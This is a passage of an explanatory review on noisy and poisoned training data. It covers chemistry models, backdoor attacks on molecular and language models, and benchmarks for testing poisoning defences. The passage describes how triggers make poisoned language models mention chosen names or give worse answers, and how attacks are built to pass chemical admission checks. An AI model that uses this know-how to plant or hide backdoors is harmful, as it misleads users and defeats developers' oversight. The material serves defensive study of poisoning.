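| None | 2.38 million | 68.5% | 74.2% |
| 10% | 2.14 million | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 1.90 million | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 1.78 million | 69.2% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 1.67 million | 68.1% | 73.0% |
| 40% | 1.43 million | 66.3% | 71.0% |

Removing a quarter of the training data raised first-guess accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. With about 131,500 test reactions, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.13 points, so the choice of test reactions is unlikely to explain the gain. But the gain is small, and accuracy within two guesses fell slightly. The true gain may be larger, because Toniato and colleagues didn't clean the test set, so a correct prediction for a wrongly recorded reaction counts as an error.

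They also removed reactions at random for comparison, and accuracy hardly changed even when 40% were gone. Many of the reactions must therefore be redundant, so if a model stays accurate after losing a quarter of its data, that doesn't show that the removed reactions were wrong. When the forgetting method removed 40%, it did clearly worse than random removal, so by then it must have been deleting unusually informative reactions, like the often-forgotten images in Toneva and colleagues' experiments.

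### Did the method find the errors?

Toniato and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding errors to the data. They first shuffled the products among a set of reactions, so that most starting materials were paired with an unrelated product. The method identified 99% of these reactions as wrong. The model never learned them, which is surprising because networks can memorise random labels, but it made only 34 passes through a very large dataset and used dropout.

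Subtler errors were harder to find. Toniato and colleagues replaced each product with a trained model's third guess, which is usually wrong but chemically similar to the right answer. The model never learned 60% of these reactions. About 90% were either never learned or forgotten at least once, but removing every such reaction would also delete much good data, because many correct reactions are forgotten at least once.

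The most direct evidence comes from human experts, who examined 250 of the reactions that the method had removed from the real data at the 25% level and judged 77.2% of them to be wrong. If this sample is representative, around 136,000 of the roughly 595,000 removed reactions were not wrong. Toniato and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting alone can't distinguish a rare reaction from an incorrect one. Feldman described the same difficulty for rare examples in general. In chemistry, it could lead the method to remove a model's only example of an unusual but useful reaction.

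The safe amount to remove also depends on the dataset. In an open collection of about one million reactions, Toniato and colleagues found that removing 10% already lost important information. Randomly removing only unclassified reactions was also harmful once the removals exceeded 15% of the dataset. Many reactions that fit no standard type are evidently correct.

Cleaning the data also made the model's confidence more even across types of reaction. Uneven confidence biases any system that uses it to choose between types. Toniato and colleagues measured how much the distributions of confidence differed across types, with zero meaning no difference. Cleaning that removed 25% of the data lowered the figure from 0.051 to 0.031, whereas random removal had little effect. Removing 40% lowered it further, to 0.020, but the model trained on the remaining data was the least accurate, so more even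 confidence doesn't always mean better predictions.

They also trained a retrosynthesis model on the cleaned data. To test it, they gave its suggested starting materials to a reaction model and checked whether the predicted product matched the desired one. The share of matches rose by about 13 percentage points. This figure may be somewhat too high if they checked with the reaction model trained on cleaned data, as they did in some of the paper's other comparisons, because both models would have learned from the same selection of reactions.

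Using the retrosynthesis model itself to choose which reactions to remove didn't work. Its choices overlapped with the reaction model's about as much as random choices would have. This is probably because a reaction counted as learned if the model's suggestion led back to the right product, even when it didn't match the recorded starting materials. A record with a missing ingredient could therefore pass if the model suggested a complete set. Whether forgetting reveals an error depends on whether the error makes the training task harder.

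### Excluding atomic structures with large errors

The forgetting method requires a complete training run before it can remove anything, which is impractical when new data keep arriving, as they often do with machine-learning potentials. When a simulation reaches an arrangement of atoms for which the potential is unreliable, researchers run a new quantum-mechanical calculation and add the result to the training data.

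In *Lifelong Machine Learning Potentials*, Eckhoff and Reiher (2023) proposed potentials that keep learning from data arriving during a simulation, without retraining on everything they have already seen. Such data can't be cleaned in advance, so the method had to remove doubtful examples as it learned. The 2025 version has a more precise rule for removing them.

Each training example is a structure, meaning an arrangement of atoms with a calculated energy and forces. At each training step, the program selects about one thirtieth of the available structures, mostly those that the potential still predicts badly. It then compares each structure's errors with the typical errors for the dataset, measured as the square root of the average squared error. A structure receives a strike if

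energy error > 7.5 × typical energy error, or force error > 7.5 × typical force error

If both errors are below these limits the next time the program selects the structure, the count returns to zero. After 15 strikes in a row, the program permanently excludes the structure as inconsistent.

If the typical energy error is 2 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, the limit is 15 meV per atom. A correct but difficult structure might start with an error of 40 and receive several strikes, but its strike count returns to zero once the potential predicts its energy to within 15. If the recorded energy is wrong, the error is more likely to stay large, because training on similar structures with correct energies keeps moving the prediction away from the recorded value. A separate rule excludes structures whose errors are less extreme but remain large for much longer.

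This rule could easily reject correct data about unfamiliar chemistry. A potential that has already learned thousands of structures well has a low typical error, so almost any new kind of structure will exceed the limit at first. The 2025 method therefore gives new structures a grace period of up to 30 training steps, when the program can't exclude them and selects them as often as possible so that the potential has a chance to learn them. The method of Toniato and colleagues has no comparable protection for rare reactions.

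A structure can still influence training after it is excluded, because many training methods, including the one used here, base each update on an average of recent gradients. Eckhoff and Reiher estimate the structure's contribution to that average and subtract it. This prevents the structure from affecting later updates through the average, but doesn't reverse the changes it has already made to the potential.

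One test of the method used the reactions of hydrogen cyanide and water, with the data added in 16 stages in the order the search had produced them. Each of ten networks trained on 202,986 structures. On average, the program excluded 810 of them, or 0.40%, as inconsistent. It set aside another 66.2% as redundant because the potential had predicted them well for a long time. The remaining third was enough to preserve what the potential had learned in earlier stages.

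Eckhoff and Reiher conclude that the calculations were of good quality. The low figure supports this, although they had removed some highly unstable structures before training. But their main experiments included no planted errors like those of Toniato and colleagues. The 810 structures may contain faulty calculations, correct structures that the potential couldn't represent, or both. The networks excluded similar numbers of structures, but not necessarily the same ones.

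It is also unclear how much the exclusions improved the potential. The complete method reduced test errors by 78% for energies and 40% for forces compared with choosing structures at random. But it also concentrated training on badly predicted structures and protected important parameters from change. Because the method excluded so few structures, these other features may account for most of the improvement.

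The rule works best for isolated errors. If a large group of structures came from a different method of calculation, their errors would raise the typical error and therefore the limit. If those structures had something in common, the potential might also learn to predict their energies, and their errors would become small.

### Shuffled labels and random descriptors

Good test results don't prove that a model has learned any chemistry. Rodrigues describes a standard control: shuffling the labels among the examples and training the model again. The data still contain the same molecules and yields, but no longer show which belong together. A model trained on shuffled yields should do no better on new reactions than one that always predicts the average. If it does better, the original result may also have a trivial cause, such as trying so many models on a small test set that one did well by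 chance.

The comparison has to use new reactions, because a network can memorise the shuffled labels of its training examples.

In 2018, chemists disagreed about a related control, in which the labels stay the same but the inputs lose their chemical meaning. Chemistry World reports that a team including Abigail Doyle of Princeton University and Spencer Dreher of the drug company Merck & Co had developed a model to predict the yields of a widely used type of reaction in the presence of substances that inhibit it. They trained it on about 3,000 reactions, using chemical descriptors as inputs, which are numbers for properties of each ingredient, such as its orbital energies. The model accurately predicted the yields of reactions outside its training data.

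Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco, replaced the descriptors with random numbers that only identified each ingredient. The same algorithm predicted yields almost as well with these numbers. Keiser concluded that a model that succeeds without chemical information can't be using chemistry.

Random codes can work if the test reactions are new combinations of familiar ingredients. For example, if a catalyst usually gives a yield of 70% and an inhibitor lowers the yield by about 20 points whatever the catalyst, a model trained on other reactions containing each of them can predict a yield of about 50% for the two together. A random code is enough for this because it only has to identify the ingredient. The code for a new inhibitor is no use to the model, because it bears no relation to the codes of other inhibitors.

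Doyle's team pointed out in their defence that the model with random codes couldn't make predictions for compounds missing from its training data. Jesús Estrada, a member of the team, added that a fair comparison should include reactions with extreme yields, which the random models also failed to predict. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist who wasn't involved, thought the truth was probably between the two positions.

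The two sides agreed on more than it might seem. Chuang and Keiser showed that the original test couldn't distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that only recognised ingredients. The original model may still have learned some chemistry, but showing that requires tests with unfamiliar ingredients. Thesing and colleagues' networks posed the same problem, since two different rules gave the same answers on all the usual test images.

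Shuffling the labels wouldn't have revealed any of this. Both the model with chemical descriptors and the one with random codes would have predicted poorly after shuffling, which would have suggested that both had learned something real from the original labels. Both had, but the model with random codes had learned only the typical effect of each ingredient.

A later model for the same class of reactions did well on a harder test. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* describes an experiment with 11 pairs of starting materials that had previously failed to react. The model ranked 1,092 possible sets of conditions for each pair, and the researchers tried the top four in the laboratory. Of these 44 reactions, 27 had yields above 10%, and 10 of the 11 pairs had at least one reaction that worked. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but six of the pairs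 had failed only once before, so they may not have been very difficult, and some randomly chosen conditions might have worked too.

### Chemical checks against backdoors

None of the experiments above involved an attacker. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in models that predict molecular properties. The models represent each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. The trigger is a change to this graph.

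Earlier studies usually assumed that any altered graph could enter the training data. In practice, chemical software processes the records first and rejects many that make no chemical sense. Nguyen and colleagues represented this step with a check called ChemGuard. A record contains a molecule both as a line of text and as a graph, and it must meet two requirements:

- The software must be able to read the text as a chemically valid molecule, in which, for example, no atom has too many bonds.
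- The graph that the software builds from the text must have the same atoms and bonds as the graph in the record.

The check also applies when the model is in use. If an altered molecule fails the check, the model makes no prediction and the attack counts as unsuccessful.

Nguyen and colleagues define the effective poisoning rate as the share of an attacker's poisoned records that pass the check. This differs from the poisoned share of the training data. If an attacker poisons 100 of 1,000 records and 8 pass, the effective poisoning rate is 8%, but poisoned records make up only 8 of the remaining 908, or about 0.9%.

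They tested four earlier attacks and a new one, designed to pass the check, on four public datasets. BBBP records whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, BACE whether they block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, SIDER which side effects drugs have, and Tox21 whether molecules are toxic in various tests. The attacker attempted to poison 10% of the data. The ranges cover the four earlier attacks:

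| Dataset | Earlier attacks: success without the check | Earlier attacks: success with the check | Earlier attacks: poisoned records admitted | New attack: success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 61–73% | 46–54% | 8–13% | 69% |
| BACE | 48–83% | 13–27% | 10–17% | 99% |
| SIDER | 50–86% | 45–53% | 5–11% | 99% |
| Tox21 | 43–97% | 17–25% | 24–26% | 82% |

The check rejected at least three quarters of the earlier attacks' poisoned records on average, even though Nguyen and colleagues had adapted those attacks to produce valid molecules where possible. The attacks' success rates fell in every case, most sharply on BACE and Tox21. On SIDER, however, one attack's success rate fell only from 50% to 45%.

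On BBBP, one earlier attack succeeded 54% of the time with the check in place, although only 8% of its poisoned training records passed. Rejected molecules count as failures, so at least 54% of the altered test molecules must have passed the same check. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain in their main results why the two pass rates differ. The admission rates also varied between runs, often by more than their average. The results therefore show that the check weakens these attacks, but not precisely by how much.

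The new attack submitted only records that passed, so its admission rate was necessarily 100%. Clean accuracy fell slightly on three datasets, from 71.6% to 70.6% on BACE, from 63.3% to 60.8% on SIDER and from 97.2% to 96.3% on Tox21. It fell more on BBBP, from 86.3% to 81.1%. Some of the attack's apparent success may come from ordinary mistakes, since even the unpoisoned model got more than a third of the answers wrong on SIDER.

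### Why valid molecules with wrong labels still work

ChemGuard tests whether a molecule is possible, not whether its label is correct. Poisoned records that pass can therefore still plant a backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues removed a part of the attack that made poisoned molecules resemble genuine examples of the attacker's chosen class. The attack's success rate fell only from 98.9% to 97.9% on BACE, and by less than one point on the other datasets. The resemblance mattered only for avoiding detection. When the researchers applied a general-purpose filter for unusual examples, the attack without this part succeeded only 28.6% to 42.4% of the time, whereas the full attack's success rate fell by at most about one point.

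Wrong labels are also harder to notice in chemistry than in photographs, because someone usually has to measure a new molecule's toxicity. The attack creates molecules that may never have been tested, so there may be no correct label to compare with. Some of the attacker's labels may even be true, because changing a molecule can change its properties. Nguyen and colleagues note that their similarity measures don't guarantee that the altered molecules behave like the originals in the body.

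The paper describes ChemGuard as a basic first check. Real laboratories may also check whether the molecule can be made, compare the data with the original test results, or have experts review the data. The experiments didn't include these steps, which might catch some of the valid but mislabelled molecules. The main tests also used a small network and a much higher poisoning rate than most of the language-model experiments.

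Few studies seem to have examined deliberate poisoning of machine-learning potentials. Eckhoff and Reiher's rule might remove planted structures with very large errors, but it wasn't designed for an attacker who keeps each error small. The results for property models can't be assumed to hold for models that predict reactions. Toniato and colleagues' model never learned the reactions with shuffled products, but those errors followed no common pattern. A backdoor has a consistent pattern that is often easy to learn, so a method that removes hard or frequently forgotten examples could leave it in the data.

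## How is robustness to poisoning tested?

An attack's success rate depends on how the victim trains the model, how much poisoned data the training set contains, and which inputs the researchers test. The same attack can therefore appear very effective in one paper and nearly harmless in another. A good test separates the effect of the poison from other possible causes of the same result.

### The parts of a complete test

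Suppose a company wants to know whether poisoned fine-tuning data could make its model recommend a certain brand when a trigger appears. It needs two models with the same training, except that only one of them receives the poison. Testers give both models the same prompts, with and without the trigger, and count how often each one names the brand. Invented results might look like this:

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
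|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned control | 4% | 9% |
| Poisoned | 5% | 40% |

The 40% rate overstates the attack's effect because the control also reaches 9% with the trigger, perhaps because the trigger is a phrase people use when shopping. The poison adds 31 percentage points with the trigger and one without it. The control must go through the same fine-tuning on clean data, because a comparison with the original model would also count changes caused by the clean examples.

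Repeating the training with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, shows how much the results vary by chance. The poisoned examples should also vary between runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, note that repeated runs of the same attack on image classifiers often give very different results, because each run poisons a different random selection of images. In their tests, the method of selecting images mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

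Testers also need to try several amounts of poison. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula for how often Llama-3-8B would mention Tesla, the name they were trying to insert. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The model would therefore look safe if tested only at 1% and almost defenceless if tested only at 5%. The formula implies very little effect below 1%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

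Testers should vary the amount of clean data separately from the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues did, to show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data.

A test for poisoning needs three kinds of input. Ordinary inputs show whether poisoning has harmed the model generally, and inputs with the trigger show whether the attack works. Near-miss inputs, which resemble the trigger without matching it, show what the model has learned to react to. Without them, testers could mistake a model that misbehaves after any odd string for one with a backdoor tied to the specific trigger.

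### Inputs that resemble the trigger

Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of near-miss inputs on which the model behaves normally. A high value means the backdoor is precise.

Some backdoors respond to much more than the original trigger. In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, every training prompt stated a year, with two earlier years in the clean examples and two later years in the poisoned ones. A separate model scored the answers for helpfulness. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 with the earlier years and 27 with the later ones. It also scored 28 and 32 with two even later years absent from training, so it had apparently learned something like "after a certain date". A filter that blocked only the two years in the poisoned data would have missed the new ones.

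Results for images are less regular. When Wu and colleagues moved the trigger in CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor often still worked if the new position was at the same height, but not if it was higher or lower. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, so one near-miss test can't establish how closely an input must match the trigger in general.

### Measuring different kinds of damage

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that produces gibberish by measuring how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to a language model. They used perplexity because gibberish has no single wrong answer to count. They had each model continue passages it hadn't seen in training, with and without the trigger, and averaged the rise over 300 prompts.

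Average perplexity can hide large differences between prompts. A rise of 50 could mean that every continuation became somewhat strange, or that perplexity rose by 200 for a quarter of them and stayed normal for the rest. Perplexity is also a poor measure of fluent misbehaviour, because a well-written false claim may have no higher perplexity than a true one. Souly and colleagues measured the language-switching backdoor by counting the answers that switched. When one wrong answer can take many forms, testers have to add up the probabilities of all the forms, as Krestnikov did.

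Tests of defences for classifiers need another measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. If a defence stops a triggered stop sign from being read as a speed-limit sign, the model may still call it a yield sign. In Wu and colleagues' tests, defences restored the correct label less completely on datasets with more classes, which have more possible wrong labels.

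They also combine attack success and clean accuracy in a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in either attack success or clean accuracy counts as a fall of zero. If a defence lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, it scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2, or 0.925. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence instead reduces a ten-class model to guessing, both figures drop to 10% and it scores 0.51. A useless defence may therefore score slightly above 0.5, so readers need to see the attack success and clean accuracy figures as well as the score.

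Testers need separate questions to detect damage to untargeted topics. Counting how often an inserted name appears in those answers would miss the broad misalignment that bad advice can cause. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared the quality of triggered answers. Another model judged Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred answers 58% of the time when Qwen was trained on clean data, but only 26% of the time after one of the attacks.

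To test whether a backdoor persists, researchers continue training the model on clean data and measure attack success again. One measurement isn't enough, because the result can depend on when it is taken. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

### What a failed attack can show

Suppose testers try a trigger on 300 prompts and the backdoor never appears. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

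0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

The chance would be even smaller at any higher rate. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% remains possible, which would mean about 10,000 bad answers in a million triggered prompts.

As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 100 trials the limit is 3%, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials. The rule is too rough for very few trials. With ten, it gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

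The calculation also assumes independent trials of whatever is being estimated. Testing one trained model on 300 prompts shows how that model behaves, but not how often repeating the training with the same poison would produce a backdoor. To estimate that frequency, researchers have to count each trained model as one trial. Souly and colleagues trained 24 models with 100 poisoned documents, and none learned the backdoor. Even if all 24 are treated as repeats of one experiment, despite their different sizes, up to 12% of such models could still learn it.

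Checks on incoming data call for a different calculation. Suppose an attacker tries to poison 5% of a dataset, but only a fifth of the poisoned records pass the checks:

5% × 20% = 1%

The effective rate is therefore about 1%, although Nguyen and colleagues use that term for the 20% of poisoned examples that pass the checks. If a paper reported only the initial 5%, readers would mistake the checks' protection for the model's own resistance. An attacker who learned to pass the checks could expose the same model to five times as much poison.

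### Published attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the convex polytope attack, and two backdoor attacks all did far worse outside their original settings. Convex polytope, for example, succeeded 88% of the time in roughly its original setting, but only 0.67% of the time when networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

To find out why, the researchers changed one condition at a time. Randomly cropping and mirroring the training images alone reduced the convex polytope attack's success rate to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a more common type of network. Several of the original experiments were also described as tests of transfer learning, where a network trained on one dataset is adapted to another, but the two datasets overlapped.

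The original tests were often small and used hand-picked classes. One paper mostly tested attacks that tried to make networks mistake airplanes for frogs, and success varied greatly between pairs of classes. Three of the papers ran 10, 30 and 50 trials respectively. Even ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then compared six attacks with the same randomly chosen images and the same limit on visible changes. In the transfer tests, the attacker either had the exact network that the victim would adapt or had only a different one. The table gives success rates in per cent, including results for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes:

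| Attack | CIFAR-10: same network | CIFAR-10: different network | CIFAR-10: from scratch | Tiny ImageNet: same network | Tiny ImageNet: different network | Tiny ImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Geiping and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
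| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Most attacks did much worse here than in their original settings, but bullseye polytope was very effective when the attacker had the victim's network. When the victim's network was trained from scratch, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.33% on CIFAR-10. Part of this difference may come from the test setup, because the victim's network on Tiny ImageNet had the same design as the attacker's, while the CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three designs, only one of which the attacker had.

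Each zero in the last column comes from only 25 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. The limit on visible changes was also stricter than in some of the original papers, and an attacker could ignore it if nobody will inspect the images.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that reporting the percentage of poisoned images without the number is misleading. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the dataset size, which changed the number of poisoned images. Success rates followed no consistent trend, and two attacks switched ranks, so dataset size could determine which one looked stronger.

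### Many attacks against many defences

BackdoorBench extends such comparisons to defences. An earlier conference version had 8 attacks and 9 defences, and the 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of these attacks against 16 of the defences, using four image datasets, four types of network and five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. They report 11,492 results, about three quarters of the 15,360 possible combinations.

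Most defences reduced attack success without much loss of accuracy on clean data. They easily handled the attack from *BadNets*, which many papers use as a test case, but another 2017 attack, published by Chen and colleagues, remained effective against most of them. A defence tested only against the *BadNets* attack may therefore look better than it is. Most defences also did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, which have fewer classes.

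Poisoning more of the training data sometimes made an attack easier to stop. One defence continues training the model on a small set of clean images. As the poisoning rate rose, attack success after this defence first increased and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues found that, for one attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean images correctly, so further training on them changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the training changed it much more. Another defence sets aside 500 suspicious images, which were all clean at the 5% rate and all poisoned at 10%. Testing either defence only at a high poisoning rate would greatly overstate how well it works against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

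The effectiveness of many defences also depended heavily on their settings. Researchers who know the attack can choose the settings that work best against it, but a real defender has to choose them without knowing what the attacker did.

### Poisoned preferences

Fu and colleagues built PoisonBench to test preference learning, in which a language model trains on pairs of answers with the better one marked. The version they presented at a conference in 2025 covered 22 models. In four of its eight scenarios, the attacker wants the model to mention a particular name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the other four, the attacker wants the model's answers to be worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The poisoning rate was 3% for the first group and 5% for the second. All the main tests used the same trigger.

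Averaged over the four names and subjects, the attacks raised the rate of mentions by between 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9B) and 81.9 (Qwen-1.5-14B). Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. Without the trigger, 21 of the 22 models stayed within three points of their clean controls on average, and the other, Llama-2-13B, differed by seven. The attacks on answer quality reduced helpfulness and instruction-following much more than truthfulness or honesty.

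These figures depend heavily on the choice of trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack, the increase for Llama-3-8B ranged from 5 to 97 points. The trigger in the main tests gave 5.6, which makes the model look resistant to an attack that can succeed almost completely with a different trigger. Llama-3-8B resisted better than Qwen-1.5-14B with six of the triggers and worse with the other two, so even a ranking of models may not hold for an untested trigger.

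Fu and colleagues also compared five training methods on Llama-2-7B. One was designed to tolerate mislabeled preferences, but it lowered the average success of attacks on answer quality only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Tolerating label noise may help little when the wrong preferences all agree.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks include attacks that don't use a special string as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, could make a model mention a particular year, animal, place or name whenever it did that task. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones.

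For poems, the average success rate across 16 versions of the attack was 38.8%. With the most effective version against each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. Testing only one version could therefore greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. The attack's design mattered more than the model's size. Success fell from 34% for 100-word texts to 12% for 1,000-word texts.

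The inserted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to other tasks, although one combination of model and attack reached 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one point, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning. Sun and colleagues estimated the error by repeating text generation three times for each version, which doesn't measure differences between training runs.

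*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the PoisonBench procedure so that the trigger is the topic of artificial intelligence and the attacker wants the model to express a negative view of it. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, two models expressed this view more often on new prompts while still improving on an ordinary benchmark. A developer who chose training data by benchmark scores might therefore accept the poisoned set. The attack carried over only partially from the models' preferences to their written answers, so comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two given answers can overstate how often it will write the attacker's answer.

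Another benchmark, BackdoorLLM, also covers attacks that change a model's weights or internal activity directly. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the benchmark's results show that backdoors are feasible in a range of language models and suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them.

### Unknown triggers and attackers who adapt

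In all of these experiments, the researchers know the trigger because they chose it. The owner of a model that someone else may have poisoned does not. If 300 ordinary prompts produce no bad answers, the owner can be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers is below about 1%, but only for ordinary prompts. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million and the backdoor works every time, the owner would need to test about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Low attack success with a known trigger is therefore little evidence that the model has no other backdoors.

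In a fairer test of a detection method, one team would plant backdoors in some models and leave others clean, and a second team would search for the backdoors without knowing the triggers. The results should include false alarms on the clean models, since a method could catch all the backdoored models simply by flagging every model it is given.

Tests also make a defence look stronger than it is when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. The chemical admission check looked strong against four older attacks, but an attack designed to pass it remained effective. Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which newer attacks quickly defeat defences by breaking the assumptions behind them. Testers should therefore let the attacker know how the defence works and redesign the poison to get past it. Even then, a defence that survives has only withstood the attacks the testers tried, so some researchers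 look for certificates that cover every attack up to a stated size.

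## What can be guaranteed against any poisoning?

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under any poisoning up to a stated size, such as nine inserted examples. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. *FCert* (2024), a paper on classifiers that learn from a handful of examples, points out that a strong attack tailored to an uncertified defence can break it. A certificate doesn't show that the prediction is correct, and it doesn't cover larger attacks.

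Other proofs set limits that no defence can overcome.

### How much malicious data can a learner withstand?

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked what share of malicious examples any learning method could tolerate. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β, and with probability β an attacker supplies whatever example they like. The attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must succeed for every possible rule and distribution. Kearns and Li proved that it can get its error below e only if

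β < e / (1 + e)

For an error of 10%, the limit on the share of poisoned examples is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. More data or computing power can't raise it. The proof needs only the mild condition that two of the possible rules agree on some inputs of each class and disagree on others in both directions.

The argument constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter must learn about four kinds of message. Kind C is always spam and kind D is always legitimate. Under the first rule, A is spam and B is legitimate, while the second rule reverses them. For every 100 genuine messages of each class, the attacker adds 10 with the wrong label:

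| True rule | Source | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Genuine | 90 C, 10 A | 90 D, 10 B |
| First | Attacker | 10 B | 10 A |
| Second | Genuine | 90 C, 10 B | 90 D, 10 A |
| Second | Attacker | 10 A | 10 B |

Under both rules, the training data contain 90 C, 10 A and 10 B labelled spam, and 90 D, 10 A and 10 B labelled legitimate, so the filter has no way to determine which rule is true. However it classifies A and B, it will misclassify at least 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail under one of the rules. The attacker supplied 10 of every 110 messages, which is the 9.1% in the formula. A filter that classified A and B at random, with equal odds, would get only 5% of each class wrong, so this form of the limit applies to filters that always give the same message the same answer.

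Kearns and Li also showed that if β is less than e/4, or 2.5% for an error of 10%, a learner with enough data can succeed by choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples. If there are finitely many rules, the learner can find this one by checking them all, although that may take impractically long.

A learner needs far more data as the malicious share approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the malicious share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. For an error e of 10%, raising the malicious share from 8% to 9% reduces Δ from 0.0109 to 0.0009, which makes the first term 144 times larger.

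*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that random label noise imposes no comparable limit on two-class problems, as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

The 9.1% figure describes the worst case, where even the distribution of genuine data favors the attacker, so the same share of poison may do less damage with a real dataset. A model with a low average error can also still misclassify the specific input an attacker may care about, such as one stop sign.

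### Moving a mean and moving a median

Statisticians were working on bad data well before computer scientists took up malicious examples. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) traces the field of robust statistics to the work of Huber, Tukey and Hampel in the 1960s and 1970s. In Huber's contamination model, the data come from a mixture:

(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

P is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, ε is the contaminated share, and Q can be any distribution. Q is fixed in advance, so this contamination can't react to the learner as Kearns and Li's attacker can.

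The mean minimises squared loss, so one point can move it without limit. In the earlier example, changing one value from 5 to 101 moved the mean from 2 to 26, while the median, which minimises absolute loss, stayed at 1. Moving the median outside the range of the good points takes about as many bad points as good ones.

The median still moves a little. If 10% of the data are contaminated and all lie on the high side, 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the genuine data lie below the median of the mixture. For a normal distribution, that is an error of 0.14 standard deviations, and collecting more data from the same mixture won't reduce it.

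Small errors like this add up when each example consists of many numbers. Taking the median of each number separately leaves an error of up to 0.14 standard deviations in each. With 10,000 numbers per example, the estimate could be 0.14 × √10,000, or 14 standard deviations, from the true centre. Statisticians knew of estimators that avoid this growth, but for a long time nobody could compute one efficiently. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys the work that produced the first efficient methods for estimating means and covariances in many dimensions.

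One of the main ideas is that contaminated examples can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. Suppose the genuine data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the contaminated 10% all lie a distance L away in one direction. They move the mean by 0.1L and add about 0.09L² to the variance in that direction. Moving the mean by 1 requires L = 10, which adds 9 to a variance that should be 1. A program can find the direction with too much variance, remove the most extreme examples along it and repeat. Moving the mean by only 0.1 requires L = 1, which adds just 0.09 to the variance. The program could miss that, but the damage is small too.

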